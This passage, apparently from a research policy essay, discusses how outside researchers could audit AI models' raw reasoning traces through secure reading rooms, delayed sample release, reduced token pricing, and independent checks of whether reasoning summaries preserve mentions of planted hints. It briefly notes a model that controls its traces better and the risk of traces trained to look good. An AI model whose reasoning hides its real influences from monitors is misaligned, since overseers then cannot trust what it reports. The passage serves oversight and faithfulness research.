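In a secure reading room, researchers would read traces on the developer's computers and take away only their labels and statistics, so there would be little risk of copying. Researchers who submit their own prompts wouldn't need to see customers' data. Evaluators already have ways to limit leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels that restrict who knows what, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic can't share its work even with colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

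Deciding who may read the traces is the harder problem. A developer may prefer researchers who have been favorable to it, so a funder or public body should choose the readers. Having to travel to read the traces would also exclude many researchers. Those researchers could instead send a classifier for the developer to run on the traces, as METR did in its pilot on o3, but they should ask for a large random sample as well as the highest-scoring cases.

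Delayed release would suit researchers without such connections. A developer could publish a sample of a model's traces some months after the model's release, when competitors have less to gain from copying them. An outsider should choose the prompts, because a company that selects its own examples can leave out the embarrassing ones. Using test prompts also protects customers' privacy. The developer would still have to remove dangerous material, and should state how many traces it cut for this reason.

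A delay makes the evidence less useful for decisions about current models. With a six-month delay, GPT-5.5's traces would have come out in October 2026, a month after the release of Astra, which controls its traces far better. Publication could also pressure developers to train traces to look good, though a small, late sample would create less pressure than showing traces live to every user.

Researchers may have a simpler way to get older traces. Anthropic lets them request certain retired models at standard API prices, so they could ask whether it would still provide Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its full reasoning visible. The model is far behind the frontier, but outsiders could use it to check Anthropic's 2025 faithfulness results for one of the models tested.

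### Research pricing and checks of summaries

Developers could also charge researchers less for reasoning tokens. If reasoning cost half as much on Opus 5.5, the hint study would fall from $1,526 to $826, which is still more than the $763 it costs in batches. A special price is worth negotiating only if it saves much more than the batch discount or applies to agents, which often can't use batches. If Anthropic charged nothing for reasoning, the hint study would cost $126.

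Cheap reasoning tokens raise no new privacy problem, but they could attract companies that want cheap answers to train on. The developer would therefore need to vet applicants and limit the volume. It would then be choosing its own critics again, unless it published the criteria and offered the low price to anyone who met them. Free tokens can also raise doubts about researchers' independence. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but receives access and tokens from developers.

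Independent checks of summaries would give the most information for the least exposure of raw traces. An evaluator who already has trace access would run hint tests, compare each raw trace with its summary, and publish the share of hint mentions in the traces that also appear in the summaries. The earlier example lacked this number. In that example, 40% of the available summaries mentioned the hint, but the true rate for their traces could have been anywhere from 40% to 100%.

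A modest sample would narrow that range considerably. Suppose the evaluator finds 400 raw traces that mention the hint, and half of the matching summaries mention it too. The 95% confidence interval for the survival rate is then about 45% to 55%. If the summariser never invents mentions and the same rate applies to the hint study, between 73% and 89% of the study's 1,800 traces mention the hint. If 15% of answers switch and 60% of the traces for those answers mention the hint, finding 400 such traces takes about 4,450 hinted calls, which cost $388 on Opus 5.5.

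METR has done similar work on Anthropic's published documents. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* report, METR drew on a version of the document that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one, and tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. A check of summaries would reveal even less, since the evaluator would publish a few percentages and no trace text. The evaluator could use its own prompts, so customers' privacy wouldn't be at stake. Only one organisation would need access, and every researcher who studies summaries could use the result.

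The survival rate would apply only to the model, summariser and kinds of prompt tested. A rate measured on exam questions might be far too high for long agent tasks. The evaluator would also have to repeat the check whenever the developer changed the summariser, so developers would need to announce such changes. If a developer let the evaluator see both texts, a funder could pay for checks across several models and task types, at a few hundred dollars each, for less than many agent studies cost.
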